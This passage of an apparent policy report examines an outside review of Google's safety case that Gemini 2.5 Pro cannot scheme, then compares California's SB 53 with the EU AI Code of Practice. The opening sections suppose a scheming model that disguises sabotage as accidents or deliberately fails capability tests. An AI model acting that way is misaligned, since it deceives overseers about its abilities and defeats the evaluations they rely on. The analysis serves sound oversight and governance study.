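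The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest. They defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Google could also reply that its safety case was about deliberate sabotage, whereas both examples were mistakes. But the CrowdStrike example contradicts the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. And if oversight can miss an accidental change, a scheming model might be able to make a similar change that looks like an accident.

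The premise that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities depended on tests. The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They did not publish figures, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose a model without the relevant abilities would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with them would fail only 10% of the time. Failure is then strong evidence that the model lacks the abilities:

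0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

But a scheming model might fail on purpose. If a capable model would hide its abilities and fail 80% of the time, the same result means much less:

0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2

Barrett and colleagues found that Google had not ruled out that the model failed the tests deliberately. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

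They also found it hard to tell what the safety case covered. Google did not define "severe harm", and elsewhere had said that society should decide what it means. It said the argument applied to "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of its roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not say what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held. This matters because AI companies have commercial reasons to improve their models' awareness of their situation, and each improvement weakens the safety case.

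#### Whether anyone used it to make a decision

Barrett and colleagues also read Google's framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They still could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research.

If the case was only research, some of the criticism is too harsh, because the critics applied the standard for a deployment decision. For instance, they complained that Google had not supplied the engineering analysis a company would normally prepare for a dangerous system, which a research paper doesn't need. If Google relied on the case to make a deployment decision, that complaint is serious. Google could have settled the question with one sentence in the model card saying whether it had relied on the case.

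The review is good evidence that outsiders can check the reasoning in a safety case once they have it. The reviewers had very little help from Google, which clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The work took about four person-months, a small effort for a company of Google's size. The reviewers praised Google for publishing the case and its tests, and said the gaps they found reflected the state of the field.

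The safety case is weaker evidence that outsiders can check decisions about safeguards, because it was an argument that the model lacked a dangerous ability and didn't have to show that filters or account checks would stop an attacker. A safety case about the risk of biological weapons would have to show that, and Google couldn't safely publish everything in it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a company in this position should say that it is withholding evidence, explain what part the evidence plays in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Google published no such version of its safety case for Deep Think.

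Reviewers who have regular contact with a company can do more. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early, asked for the missing analysis and then continued. They chose not to because they could only respond to a finished paper. A release decision would also need a faster review than theirs, and they left open whether that is possible.

### What California and the European Union require

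California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal governance.

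The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still meet their duties under the Act.

| Question | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer describe safeguards for each risk level? | No. It must describe how it applies safeguards after assessing a model against its thresholds | Yes, in general terms, for each tier of risk |
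| Must it say in advance what risk is acceptable? | No. It must describe how it reviews whether safeguards are adequate | Yes. It must define measurable tiers and justify how it uses them |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation | Yes, as a commitment it makes by signing |
| What must it show a regulator? | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Its full framework, and a report on each model justifying the decision to release it |
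| What must it show the public? | Its framework, and summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model | Summaries of both documents, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |

The Code goes further than SB 53 by requiring a description of the safeguards that each tier of risk would call for, which is roughly the mapping that Google left unfinished in 2024. Version 3.1 may satisfy this, since it gives each critical capability level (CCL) a recommended security level and a list of possible deployment safeguards, and the Code requires only a high-level description. But Google also says in that version that it may decide on specific safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. Leaving more decisions until then would make it harder to argue that Google has described the safeguards in advance.

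"Measurable" could be a bigger problem, because in version 3.0, two months after the final Code appeared, Google replaced the figures in its cyber and AI research thresholds with words such as "sufficient" and "substantially". Google might answer that its tests make these words measurable, and it may have given regulators unpublished scores.

Google deleted the hold clause from its framework and no longer says there that it would stop development. But it accepted a version of that rule by signing the Code, under which a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

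Some of Google's recent changes bring its framework closer to the Code. The Code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and Google added a CCL for it in version 3.0. The Code also requires them to set a security goal that covers insiders and non-government attackers, both of whom Google's level 2+ addresses. The law gives Google a reason to keep these changes, though it may not have caused them.

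SB 53 and the Code also differ on outside testing. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and to summarise their involvement when it releases a model. A developer could presumably comply by saying that it uses them when it sees a need. The Code requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Google DeepMind says on its safety page that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate", and the Code now requires them in many cases.

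### Google's position under each law

Google's parent company exceeds California's revenue threshold, and its largest Gemini models very probably exceed the computing threshold. Google doesn't usually publish how much computing power it used to train a model, so outsiders may not be able to tell which models the law covers. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's Code, but warned that the Code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

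The GovAI member who reviewed version 3.1 notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks for complying with these laws, and that Google doesn't appear to have done so. The reviewer tentatively welcomes this. Having a single document makes it harder for Google to describe ambitious plans in one document and make legal promises only in another. It could also let California enforce any specific promise Google adds to the framework.

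When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the European duties already applied, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and California's SB 53 was not yet in force. Of the three models whose reviews Google has described most fully, only Gemini 4 Argon came out when both the Commission and California could enforce their rules.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

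Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks can give them a reason to word those frameworks vaguely. Suppose two companies' filters each block 98.6% of dangerous requests, but one company promised in its framework to block 99% and the other promised "adequate" filters. California's attorney general could sue the first company for breaking its promise but would have a much weaker case against the second, so a lawyer would advise either company to use the vaguer wording next time.

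A company could address the topics that regulators ask about without protecting its models well. METR (2025) published a sample compliance framework, based mainly on the European Code and partly on SB 53, with wording that companies could adapt. METR warned that it did not believe the sample was state of the art or would reduce risks to an acceptable level, and that the sample might not fully comply with the law.

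The fine is small for Alphabet, which weakens the incentive. Alphabet took in about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. The embarrassment of a public finding that Google broke its own safety rules would probably matter more to it. European fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Alphabet.

There is little evidence that Google loosened its rules for legal reasons. The timing is suggestive, because Google published version 3.0, which loosened several rules, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. But that version also added commitments, such as a review before every external release, and Google had already dropped its preset robustness target in February 2025, months before the legislature passed the bill.

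SB 53 also limits what a company can gain by being vague. Google must still follow the procedures it describes, so releasing a model at a CCL without the promised approval could be a violation. A large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. If Google published a claim that its safeguards "substantially reduce the risk" when its own tests showed that they barely work, the attorney general could argue that the claim was misleading, even though it sets no numerical target.

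The law also makes quiet revisions harder, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Version 3.1 was Google's first revision under this rule. Google added a note about the new lower thresholds to Flynn and colleagues' announcement of version 3.0, but its list of changes omits some of the edits that gave Google more discretion. The attorney general or a court would decide whether those edits count as material.

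### What regulators can see

Defenders of the review process can reply that a regulator may see the evidence behind the word "acceptable", even if the public can't. This reply is fairly strong in Europe. Under the Code, Google must give its framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, within five business days of confirming it. Google must also give the office a model report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must explain in detail why Google accepts the risks, including its safety margins, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Barrett and colleagues looked for much the same information in the scheming case and couldn't find it.

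The Commission can also request further documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It could therefore ask how many attacks got past Argon's safeguards and how many would have led Google to stop the release. If Google had never set a number, the Commission could ask how its criteria were measurable. Vague criteria can themselves fall short of the Code's requirements, even if the company follows them.

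California's officials routinely receive less information. The Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries about internal use, normally every three months, and reports of serious incidents. Google may remove trade secrets and sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could seek those records in an investigation. They might prove that Google skipped a promised step, but SB 53 sets no standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

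Employees can help officials work out what to ask for. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The assessors Google planned to move do the kind of work the law covers, though those based in London may not be able to rely on Californian employment law. An assessor who knows that Google released a model without approval could report a clear breach, but it would be harder to report a review they thought was too lenient unless the danger was plain.

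Neither regulator appears to have taken public action against Google over its framework by early December 2026. Officials may have examined Google's evidence and found it satisfactory, or they may not have examined it closely. Google's full reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the public would learn which only if officials or Google published something about the review.
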